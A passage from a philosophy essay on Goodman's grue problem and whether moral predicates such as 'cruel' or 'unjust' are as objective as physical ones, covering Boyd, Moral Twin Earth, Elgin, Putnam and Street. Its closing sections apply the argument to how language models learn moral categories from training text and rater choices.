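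Scorzato tries to block the trick by considering what people can measure directly. A single direct measurement gives a central value with a margin of error, and the possible values form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A direct thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 degrees, but it can't be "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

Consider an emerald that someone examines for the first time very close to *t*, with a clock accurate to a minute and a device that measures colour. In ordinary terms, the result is a narrow range of wavelengths around green and a range of times that includes *t*. This is a single convex region. In the other vocabulary, the stone is grue if the true time was before *t* and bleen if it was after, so the region splits in two:

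| | Before *t* | After *t* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grue | possible | excluded |
| Bleen | excluded | possible |

If a grue-speaker fills in the excluded cells to make a single region, she loses information that the measurement provided. If she drops one of the possible cells, she claims more precision than her instruments have. Scorzato says she could keep both convexity and precision only by postulating new laws and at least one new measurable quantity, which would make her theory longer.

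He turns this into a definition. Two formulations of a theory count as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and also allow the same measurements with the same precision. The complexity of a theory *M* is then the length of its assumptions *P* in the shortest equivalent formulation:

C(*M*) = min length[*P*(*M*′)], taken over every *M*′ equivalent to *M*.

"Ξ = 0" usually doesn't qualify, because no instrument measures Ξ directly with the required precision. Scientists should rule out a theory if some rival is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and clearly better in one of these respects.

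The proposal handles some cases better than Goodman's rules do. For example, scientists choose a new theory that fits the data with few assumptions over an old one with a long list of special corrections, even though the old one may be much better entrenched. Scorzato also argues that "grue" is hard to apply in practice long after *t*, because someone with a box of green emeralds and no record of when anyone first saw them can't say which are grue. He grants Goodman that past theories have an influence, because they affect which facts people bother to record.

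The argument doesn't fully answer someone who takes "grue" seriously, though. Nobody has yet measured an emerald at *t*, so the claim that clocks and colour meters will then behave as usual relies on ordinary projections. A grue-speaker who expects different laws at *t* will also expect instruments to behave differently. Scorzato can say that the grue-speaker's theory is more complicated, but he doesn't claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true. He wants to identify the assumptions behind scientists' choices, and he says he doesn't explain why science succeeds.

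So Scorzato's proposal threatens Step 1 without establishing realism. If it describes scientific practice correctly, something other than entrenchment separates "green" from "grue", but that separation may or may not reflect the structure of the world. The proposal also can't separate "wrong" from "grong", the counterpart that swaps verdicts in 2030, unless wrongness is a measurable property. Otherwise, a theory stated with "grong" can be exactly as short as one stated with "wrong" and predict the same observations.

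### Boyd's moral realism

Boyd's version of realism has more to offer morality, because he thinks goodness is something we can observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identifies it with a cluster of properties that help satisfy human needs and that tend to occur together and promote one another. Friendship and cooperation might be examples, since people who cooperate often become friends and friends find it easier to cooperate. He calls the theory homeostatic consequentialism. On this theory, goodness resembles a species in that a mechanism holds its cluster of properties together and some cases are borderline.

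Boyd defends the way we reason about morality by comparing it with science. Goodman thought induction needs no justification beyond reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of rules and particular judgments. Boyd thinks that in ethics it can also be a method of discovery, provided people start with approximately true beliefs. Scientists rely on their background theories in the same way, and their progress would be hard to explain if those theories were wildly wrong.

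Goodman's theory puts "green" and "wrong" on a par because both owe their standing to practice. Boyd's theory makes the parity conditional, because a moral term, like a physical one, names a real kind only to the extent that it supports induction and explanation. If "cruel" helps people predict injury and fear because cruelty, injury and fear really do occur together, then it has the same sort of claim to objectivity as "gene". A moral term that only marks what a group has agreed to condemn is closer to a conventional term like "fish fork".

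This version avoids the main defect of the rescue based on entrenchment, whose premises implied that the choice of concepts is not objective in either physics or morality. Here physics can be objective even if morality is not. But the comparison with physics no longer provides evidence that moral predicates pass the test. Each has to pass separately, and the earlier doubts about moral explanations still apply, especially to those that use "wrong" rather than "cruel".

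The encyclopedia raises a further difficulty about the starting point. Boyd thinks our moral beliefs are likely to be approximately true because our beliefs about human needs and abilities have been fairly accurate. But someone can know what people need and still ask whether satisfying those needs is what makes things good. We can easily observe that an institution feeds people, but observing that it is *good* because it feeds people requires Boyd's theory, which his critics doubt.

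### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that moral words don't name natural properties in the way Boyd's theory requires. They adapt Putnam's example of a planet where "water" names a chemically different liquid because that liquid causes people there to use the word as they do.

Väyrynen sets out the moral version in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" much as we do, to decide what to do and to evaluate actions and institutions. But suppose our use of the word responds to whatever produces the most happiness, while theirs responds to whatever a person could will as a universal law. If "good" worked like "water", it would stand for different properties on the two planets. If we called killing one person to save many "good" and they called it "not good", we would merely be talking about different things. But Horgan and Timmons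 think we would obviously be disagreeing.

If they are right, the conditional parity is doubtful. A physical word can get its reference from the kind that regulates its use, but a moral word seems to keep its meaning when a different natural kind regulates it. The word's role in guiding action then seems to determine what moral disagreement is about, and a causal theory of kinds doesn't explain that role.

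Philosophers have questioned the intuition behind the story, and Horgan and Timmons defend it against one such challenge in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. According to the encyclopedia, Boyd later replied that the features of a word's use that fix its reference may not be obvious to its users. These features may include how the word contributes to people's successes, which its users can misunderstand. On this view, our immediate sense that two communities mean the same thing by "good" isn't decisive.

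Väyrynen argues that Boyd's original theory already escapes the objection. For Boyd, a word refers to a property only if causes are at work that tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. So it isn't enough that happiness currently triggers our use of "good". We must also be able to learn about goodness and correct our mistakes. Väyrynen then considers what would happen if both communities kept reasoning about morality without bias:

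- If their views came together, Boyd could say that both words had referred to the same property all along, and that at least one community had made mistakes about it. He says something similar about past disputes over slavery.
- If their views never came together, at least one community must have started with worse beliefs, used worse methods or given the word a different role. It would then no longer be obvious that both were talking about goodness.

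This is a good defence of Boyd's theory of reference, but it makes his moral realism depend on a large empirical assumption, that unbiased moral reasoning would bring communities closer to agreement. Experiments whose results neither side controls can do this for physicists with different theories, but it is much less certain that moral reasoning would do it for communities. If it would not, each community's moral words might refer to a different property, and each community might have its own moral truths. Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, agrees that Horgan and Timmons's argument fails but sees other serious problems in Boyd's account of what moral words refer to.

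Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, keeps the comparison with "water" but thinks that moral words refer to *moral* kinds. Samples of water belong together because chemistry groups them together, even if they also share some other property, such as being liquid at 60 degrees Fahrenheit. Similarly, he thinks the best moral theory tells us which acts or institutions belong together. People may use "justice" in response to very different natural features, such as equal shares or the greatest happiness, and still be talking about a single moral kind.

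On this account, the two planets can disagree because both communities may be responding to different instances of what is in fact good. But if people on a third planet applied "just" only to whatever conformed to their social rules, and neither the rules nor anything conforming to them was even roughly just, Sayre-McCord thinks we should conclude that they weren't talking about justice. We would still disagree with them about how to act.

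The account explains moral disagreement well, but it gives up the parity that Boyd wanted. Sayre-McCord says that moral kinds matter because they are significant from a moral point of view, and they may not match any kind that matters for causal explanation. We defer to science about water and to moral theory about justice. Fitting our categories to the causal structure of the world would then support physical predicates, but moral predicates would need a different standard. We would also need a reason to think that the best moral theory is better than its rivals independently of us, and much of the dispute about moral objectivity is over whether it is.

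Moral kinds also depend on natural ones, in that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, insist that such a dependence needs an explanation. Boyd can explain it because he thinks moral properties just are natural ones. Sayre-McCord deliberately takes no position on whether they are, so his theory of what moral words mean doesn't explain the dependence.

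### What a learned moral predicate could name

The conditional parity applies to a network one predicate at a time. Suppose a pattern in a language model is strong when the model processes descriptions of cruelty. On Boyd's view, the pattern's entrenchment doesn't determine what it refers to. We have to ask what causes the pattern to keep matching the cases it applies to, and whether using it leads to successful predictions about new cases.

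The pattern might track deliberate harm indirectly. People saw or suffered cruel acts and wrote about them, and training on their writing produced the pattern. Being indirect doesn't in itself rule this out, since most people learn about genes and distant stars from what others have written. But the pattern might instead track what the company's raters disapproved of, or angry language. These three explanations agree on most of the training data, as "cruel" and "insulting" did in the earlier example of the polite but cruel letter.

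Boyd's theory suggests looking for consequences that the raters didn't supply. One could collect polite and rude letters, find out which ones frightened or humiliated the people who received them, and see whether the pattern predicts this better than it predicts the raters' approval. If it does, that would support the claim that the pattern tracks a real kind of conduct. It would not show that such conduct is wrong, because people who disagree about whether humiliation is ever deserved could accept every prediction.

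Physical predicates have to pass the same sort of test, and some may fail. An image network might sort spoons by a pattern that people call "metallic" but that tracks shininess. It would then accept chrome-coloured plastic and reject painted steel, making it a poor guide to which spoons conduct electricity. A language model's predicate for cruelty could in principle track cruelty better than this pattern tracks metal. So even if physics as a whole fits the causal structure of the world better than morality does, some physical predicates that networks learn may be no more objective than some moral ones.

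A single success doesn't meet Boyd's condition on reference, because mistakes must also tend to get corrected over time. Once training stops, a network's weights no longer change, so any correction has to come from the people who retrain it. They can check its use of "metallic" by testing the spoons, and its use of "cruel" by asking the recipients of the letters and checking for harm. But they would have to correct its use of "wrong" by their own moral judgments, unless Boyd is right that wrongness consists in something they can observe.

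Using the network may also change the people it classifies. If a website hides messages that its system labels as cruel, some writers will become kinder and others will learn to phrase cruel messages politely. The label influences writers through what they know and do, as Boyd's principle of metaphysical innocence implies, so a message that humiliates its reader is still cruel if the system fails to label it.

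## The constructivist reply: objectivity within a practice

Boyd wanted physical and moral predicates to meet a standard outside human practice. Constructivists think that neither kind does or needs to. They accept that physics and morality are on a par, and revise what objectivity means. For them, a judgment is objective if it satisfies the standards of a practice, provided that people can fail to meet those standards without realising it. They then have to explain why some standards are better than others without saying that the better ones match a ready-made world.

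### Adjusting rules and judgments to each other

Goodman begins his explanation with logic. Nobody can prove that the rules of deduction are sound without reasoning deductively, so deduction is no easier to justify than induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that we justify the rules of both in the same way, by adjusting the rules and the inferences we accept to fit each other.

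For example, traditional logicians accepted the step from "all A are B" to "some A are B". The step looks safe when it takes us from "all dogs are mammals" to "some dogs are mammals". But a landowner can truly say that all trespassers on his land must pay a fine even if nobody ever trespasses, and in that case it is false that some trespassers must pay. Modern logicians trusted their judgment about such cases and dropped the rule. In other cases they keep their rules and reject an inference that many people find tempting, such as concluding that it has rained because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet.

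The method needs some judgments to start from. In a 1947 letter to Quine and the philosopher Morton White, Goodman said he couldn't define projectibility but could usually tell whether a given predicate was projectible. He couldn't do the same for "analytic", the philosophical term for sentences that are true by meaning alone, so he saw no point in trying to define it.

Rawls took the method into ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that he worried that the moral judgments we actually make contain "irregularities and distortions". He therefore started from *considered* judgments, which people make in circumstances that suit moral thought. A judgment that someone makes in a rage, or that would make her rich, doesn't count. The person then looks for principles that fit the remaining judgments. Suppose she thinks people should always return what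 they borrow. Plato's example of a friend who lends a weapon, goes mad and asks for it back may lead her to add an exception for dangerous requests. She may then apply the new principle to another case, such as whether to return car keys to a drunk, and change her mind about it.

Baumberger and Brun require more than coherence, because a person could easily make their judgments agree by dropping every one that caused trouble. They hold that a position must also be stable between a "conservative" pull from the commitments the person began with and a "progressive" pull from the goals of inquiry. This requirement matters to anyone who wants to criticise a practice from inside it.

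### Right versions and the worlds they make

Goodman later adopted a more radical view, which he called irrealism. He held that there are only our right descriptions, which he called versions, and the worlds they make, with no ready-made world behind the versions.

Goodman's main argument is that some truths conflict. The Earth stands still in one system of astronomy and moves in another. Goodman denied that we can resolve the conflict by reading each statement as short for one beginning "according to this system". For example, Herodotus wrote that the kings of Sparta had two votes, and Thucydides wrote that they had only one. "According to Herodotus, the kings had two votes" is true even if they had no vote at all, so it gives us information about Herodotus but none about Sparta. Goodman concluded that both statements about the Earth are literally true, but of different worlds. He thought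 that if every right version has its own world, we can usually talk about versions and forget the worlds.

The astronomical example doesn't support such a large conclusion. A physicist would say that the Earth is at rest relative to someone standing on it and moves relative to the Sun. Both claims are true of the same planet in a single world. The encyclopedia also reports another difficulty, raised by Putnam. Two versions conflict only if their words have the same meaning in both, but Goodman himself doubted that we can make sense of two expressions having the same meaning, even within one language.

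Goodman thought people can't make whatever worlds they like, since false versions have no worlds. A right version has to use entrenched predicates or replace them successfully, stay reasonably simple and avoid conflict with beliefs that are more credible to begin with. He thought making a right version is as hard as realists think discovering the truth is. Goodman also recognised kinds of rightness other than truth, so a practice can have standards for its categories too.

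In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), Goodman argued that tests for right categories can't be reliable in the way a thermometer is. A thermometer is reliable if its readings match the temperature, which we can check by other means. But until a tradition has selected some kinds as relevant, there are no right or wrong categories for a test to detect. Justifying such a test therefore mainly means showing that it is authoritative.

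He had said something similar in his doctoral thesis about judging that the grass is the same green as it was a moment ago. Nobody can bring back the earlier moment to check, so the judgment is a kind of decree. But he compared us to sane monarchs: "our pronouncements are law, but we use our heads in making them".

By this standard "grong" is as bad a predicate as "grue", since no tradition of moral judgment has adopted it. A critic will say that observation can refute some predictions about emeralds but no verdicts about cruelty. A constructivist can accept this and reply that moral thinkers give considered judgments the authority that scientists give observation. That describes the difference fairly, but it doesn't show that considered judgments deserve as much trust as observation.

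Israel Scheffler, who had helped Goodman revise his rules of projection, accepted that people make versions but denied that they make the things the versions describe. Goodman's favourite example of a thing people make was the Big Dipper, which is a constellation only because people picked out those stars and named them. Putnam replied that people may plausibly be said to have made the Big Dipper, but not the stars in it. People partly decided what counts as a star, but they didn't decide whether anything meets that definition.

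Accepting irrealism in order to defend morality adds very little to the parity argument, and it requires believing that people made the stars. Entrenchment explains which concepts we use, but subjectivists claim that moral *truth* depends on us. If irrealism is right that people make the facts when they make a version, then truth depends on practice, as concepts do, in both physics and ethics. But subjectivists can restate their claim within a version. Most people accept a version in which a diamond's price depends on what buyers think and its composition doesn't, and subjectivists need only say that wrongness is like the price.

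### Elgin on relative facts and objective values

Catherine Elgin, who wrote a book with Goodman, probably comes closest to stating the whole parity argument. In *The Relativity of Fact and the Objectivity of Value* (1996), she attacks the stereotype that facts are absolute and values are matters of opinion. She thinks that sound judgments of both kinds are relative and objective at once. One can reconstruct her reasoning in six steps:

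1. Any statement of fact presupposes a scheme of categories, which settles what counts as one thing and what counts as the same kind of thing.
2. The world doesn't dictate a single scheme. People choose among workable schemes partly by deciding which differences are worth marking.
3. Those decisions are value judgments, so factual judgments are objective only if some value judgments are.
4. Once people have adopted a scheme, anyone who uses it can still get the facts wrong.
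5. Value judgments presuppose a scheme too, and people can get them wrong in the same way.
6. So judgments of fact and of value are both relative to a scheme, and both can be objective.

The reclassification of Pluto illustrates the first four steps. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must have cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto hasn't, so the number of recognised planets fell from nine to eight. That number depends on the classification scheme, which the astronomers chose because they thought some differences between bodies mattered more than others. Yet under that scheme, anyone who counts seven planets is mistaken.

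A trial can illustrate the fifth step. By the standards of many legal systems, a trial is unfair if the judge stands to gain from the verdict. If the judge owns shares in the company that won and nobody knows it, everyone in court may think the trial was fair and be wrong.

In *Between the Absolute and the Arbitrary*, Elgin rejects the assumption that any answer that isn't absolute must be arbitrary, so her conclusion is neither the rescue reading nor the deflationary one. In *Facts and values*, Railton (2003) describes two ways to bring facts and values closer together, "soften up facts" or "harden up values", and chooses the second, while Elgin does some of each. She also doesn't depend on the premise that use alone makes a category right, because the values in step 3 can count against an old category.

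Step 3 is the weakest. The astronomers' decision changed how many planets there are, but Pluto's mass and orbit stayed the same. Someone who thinks the decision was a matter of taste can still regard the mass as objective. Elgin can answer that "mass" belongs to a scheme too, but a choice of scheme determines only which facts people state, a point that parallels Dasgupta's distinction between fit and truth. The step therefore shows at most that choosing the right concepts depends on values.

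The trial example also does not rule out subjectivism. A subjectivist can agree that the spectators were mistaken and add that the standards of fairness are only what their society cares about. Moral judgments would then be objective only in the way that judgments of "offside" are. To secure more than this, Elgin has to show that some schemes of categories are better than others, since an astrologer can also make mistakes within his scheme. She can say that astrology is poor at achieving the goals of inquiry, such as prediction and understanding, but those goals are themselves values.

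### Putnam on the values inside science

Putnam argued that scientists can't avoid relying on values of this sort. His *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction* starts from the logical positivists' argument that observation can verify scientific statements but not value judgments. He calls this argument naive, partly because it assumes that each scientific statement has its own method of verification. Scientists usually test many statements together, and when a prediction fails they have to decide which one to give up.

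*Beyond the Fact/Value Dichotomy* gives an example from the history of gravitation. The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead published a rival to Einstein's theory in 1922. Physicists accepted Einstein's theory and rejected Whitehead's fifty years before anyone thought of an experiment to decide between them. Einstein's seemed a simpler way to get from special relativity to an account of gravitation.

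Putnam also mentions conservatism, the preference for keeping established principles. In Newton's physics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, *mv*. For very fast particles, this quantity is not conserved in collisions as Newton's physics requires. The new definition was

*p* = *mv* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. At everyday speeds, the two definitions give almost the same result, but at 60% of the speed of light the new momentum is 1.25 times the old. Putnam says that Einstein redefined momentum in order to keep the law of conservation. Goodman's phrase "inertia modified by invention" fits this case well.

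Putnam argues from such cases that judgments of simplicity and coherence are value judgments, since to call a theory simple or coherent is to call it good in some way and worth choosing. If no value judgment were objective, physicists in 1950 would have had no objective reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Whitehead's. So anyone who thinks the physicists had such a reason must accept that some value judgments are objective.

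In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002), Putnam answers the objection that these values are merely useful habits that happen to lead to true theories. He argues that if choosing simple and coherent theories does help us describe the world correctly, we can find that out only by relying on the same values. Like Goodman, he thinks we can't show from outside that our standards are reliable. But his point concerns what justifies our beliefs, not what makes them true. Gravity would have been the same even if physicists had chosen Einstein's theory for an irrelevant reason.

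The values in Putnam's examples are epistemic: they concern how to form beliefs. Moral values therefore don't follow from them any more than from Dasgupta's norms of thought. Putnam accepts that epistemic and ethical values differ. He objects only when philosophers turn a useful distinction between facts and values into an absolute dichotomy that makes all values matters of mere feeling. His argument therefore works against someone who thinks that moral judgments can't be objective *because* they are value judgments, but not against someone with a specific objection to moral values, such as Mackie's doubt that anything could require people to act regardless of what they want.

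Moral values sometimes affect what scientists find. In the research on divorce that Elizabeth Anderson examines, researchers who see divorce mainly as a loss tend to look for the damage it does, whereas a feminist team led by Abigail Stewart also asked whether people's lives had improved in some ways. The team's values led it to ask the question, but the answers could still have disappointed it.

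Anderson warns against inferring directly that morally better values produce better science. But she finds it reasonable that if values can legitimately influence theories, evidence can also influence values. Someone who learns how families live after a divorce may revise her opinion of divorce. Observation then has some bearing on moral judgment, which helps the constructivist. But the parity argument is about physics, and this account fits "conducts electricity" much less well than "harmed by divorce".

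### Street's constructivism without Goodman

A constructivist about ethics doesn't need Goodman's theory. On Street's theory, a person has a reason to do something if this follows from her own values and the non-moral facts. She can be mistaken about her reasons. A man who cares above all about his health, and smokes because he thinks it is harmless, has a reason to stop even if he denies it. But no set of values is correct for everyone. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who valued torturing people above everything, would have most reason to torture them. Christine Korsgaard, whose constructivism follows Kant, tries to avoid this result by arguing that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing humanity in every person.

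In her best-known argument, from 2006, Street argues that natural selection strongly influenced our basic values, such as caring for our children, because creatures with those values left more offspring. If there were moral truths independent of us, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have led us to them. A realist could reply that our ancestors survived because they detected such truths, but Street thinks this is poor science. Detecting cliffs and predators, by contrast, clearly did help them survive.

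So Street rejects parity about truth, since she assumes that facts about cliffs don't depend on anyone's attitudes but denies that moral truths are independent in the same way. She could accept everything Goodman says about which concepts are right for induction without changing her ethics. In a later paper she extends her view to reasons for belief. This brings her closer to Goodman, because a person's reason to expect green emeralds then depends on that person's standpoint, though the colour of the emeralds still doesn't.

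### Unjust categories and the reformer

If use makes a category right, then well-entrenched categories are right even when they are unjust. In 1975 activists in Ithaca, New York, began to popularise the phrase "sexual harassment" for something that many women had suffered at work. That year, a federal court in Arizona dismissed a lawsuit by two women whose supervisor had made repeated advances to them. The court treated his behaviour as a personal matter and not as discrimination. "Personal matter" had a long record of use, and "sexual harassment" had almost none. If rightness "derives from" entrenchment, the activists seem to have been wrong at first and to have become right only when enough people copied them. As with "oxygen", Goodman can call the new category an invention but can't explain why it was an improvement.

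A constructivist can reply that the practice includes much more than the record of one phrase. Many people already believed that a woman's job shouldn't depend on things unrelated to her work, and that someone who agrees under threat hasn't freely consented. Treating the supervisor's advances as a personal matter was hard to reconcile with those beliefs. The new category also helped to explain why women were leaving their jobs. So both pulls that Baumberger and Brun describe could favour the activists. Even Goodman's rules might help, because "sexual harassment" could inherit entrenchment from the established practice of making predictions about kinds of discrimination. In 1986 the US Supreme Court decided that sexual harassment can violate the same law against job discrimination that the Arizona court had applied.

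In *Objectivity's Politics*, Crary explores how a conception of objectivity could serve social justice. She notes that philosophers in the analytic tradition have mostly favoured conceptions that invite the complaint that objectivity can be oppressive. The activists' case shows why a reformer may want to keep the notion. The activists said that the courts had *overlooked* something, which is a much stronger criticism than saying that they themselves preferred a new way of talking.

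This reply creates a problem for the parity argument. If the activists were right in 1975, it was because their category fitted better with everything else people had reason to accept, not because of how often anyone had used it. A constructivist who says this has replaced entrenchment with reflective equilibrium and given up the word "only" in Step 1.

The reply also depends on some of the practice's beliefs being in tension with others. Imagine a society whose beliefs about work, consent and women all fit together and all support the supervisor. A reformer there would have no established belief to appeal to. A realist can still say that the reformer is right. A constructivist must either deny this or find a wider practice that includes the society. Street's Caligula presents the same problem for a single person. Chemists who believed in phlogiston were in a different position, because their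 metals would have gained weight when burned no matter how well their beliefs fitted together.

### Metals and justice in different communities

Communities differ more about justice than about metals, so entrenchment may produce agreement about metals and relativism about justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes relativism as the view that one thing depends on another and varies with it. Its examples include the claims that justice is relative to local norms and that measurements of temperature are relative to a scale. Relativity to a temperature scale is harmless because a formula, *F* = 1.8*C* + 32, converts Celsius readings into Fahrenheit, so 20 degrees Celsius is 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

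People sort metals in different ways. The Mandarin word *tóng* covers copper, brass and bronze, and the usual word for brass means "yellow *tóng*", so a Mandarin speaker and an English speaker might group the same samples differently. But each can learn the other's categories, and both will find that brass conducts electricity only about a quarter as well as pure copper. Their categories differ in the same way as the two temperature scales.

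Disagreements about justice are often harder to resolve. Thomas Aquinas thought it unjust in itself to charge interest on a loan, and most people in modern commercial societies disagree. No formula converts one verdict into the other. Interest may be unjust by the standards of the medieval church and just by those of a modern bank, but a lender who is wondering whether to charge a poor widow interest still has to decide. If objectivity means meeting the standards of a practice, there may be an objective answer within each community but no objective way to settle disagreements between them.

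Part of this variation comes from different circumstances. A medieval loan often went to a neighbour whose harvest had failed, whereas a modern loan may pay for a factory. The same principle, that nobody should profit from another's desperation, could condemn interest in the first case and allow it in the second. Communities also trade and argue with one another, so they need some common standards. A constructivist can treat this larger exchange as the relevant practice and hope that reflection will bring people closer to agreement. Elgin would add that a claim can be relative to a scheme and still be objective. The number of planets, for example, depends on how we define "planet", but it is a matter of fact once the definition is fixed.

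These points reduce the variation, though by how much is an empirical question. They don't remove the difference between the two domains. Metallurgists from separate traditions reach the same results because of how copper behaves when they test it. Constructivists can accept this explanation, since it belongs to a scientific practice they share with everyone else. But nothing so independent of the judges seems to bring moral communities into agreement, unless injustice has observable effects of the kind Railton describes.

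### Whose use a training corpus contains

This difference matters for language models because a training corpus represents some communities' habits much more than others'. By OpenAI's count, about 93% of the words in the training text of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, were English. Developers have since added more text in other languages, but people who write a lot online still count for more than people who write little.

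Suppose a corpus contains text from two communities. Members of community A call charging interest unjust in 5% of the sentences where they judge it, and members of community B do so in 95%. Both communities say that copper conducts electricity in 99% of the sentences where they discuss whether it does. If nothing in a sentence indicates who wrote it, a model that minimises the usual training loss will give each word a probability equal to its overall frequency. If *a* is the share of the relevant text that comes from A, the probability of "unjust" is 0.05*a* + 0.95(1 − *a*).

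| Share of text from community A | Probability that the model calls interest unjust | Probability that it says copper conducts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The mixture determines the model's probable answers about interest but doesn't affect its answers about copper. If both communities were wrong about copper, the model would reproduce their mistake, but anyone with a battery and a bulb could discover it.

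Real text usually contains clues about its writer. A sentence that quotes Aquinas is more likely to condemn interest than one from a business newspaper. A model can use such clues to predict each community's verdicts separately. It then learns the predicates "what members of A call unjust" and "what members of B call unjust", much like the anthropologist who can predict the villagers' condemnations without sharing them. Neither predicate is "unjust" as A's or B's members use it when they condemn something. When a company trains the model to answer moral questions directly, the people who choose which answers to reward also influence which of these predicates it relies on. The habits that matter most may then be those of a few hundred recent raters and the staff who wrote their instructions, rather than those of the millions who wrote the corpus.

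A constructivist doesn't have to give this outcome any authority. Rawls excluded verdicts that people reach in anger or for their own advantage, but next-word training includes them. The frequency of "unjust" in a corpus is therefore a poor measure of what its writers would accept on reflection. A company could correct a model's use of "copper" by testing the metal. To correct its use of "unjust", the company could try asking people from many communities to judge cases calmly, hear one another's reasons and revise their answers. If it trained the model on the results, a constructivist would have some reason to trust the model's use of the word.
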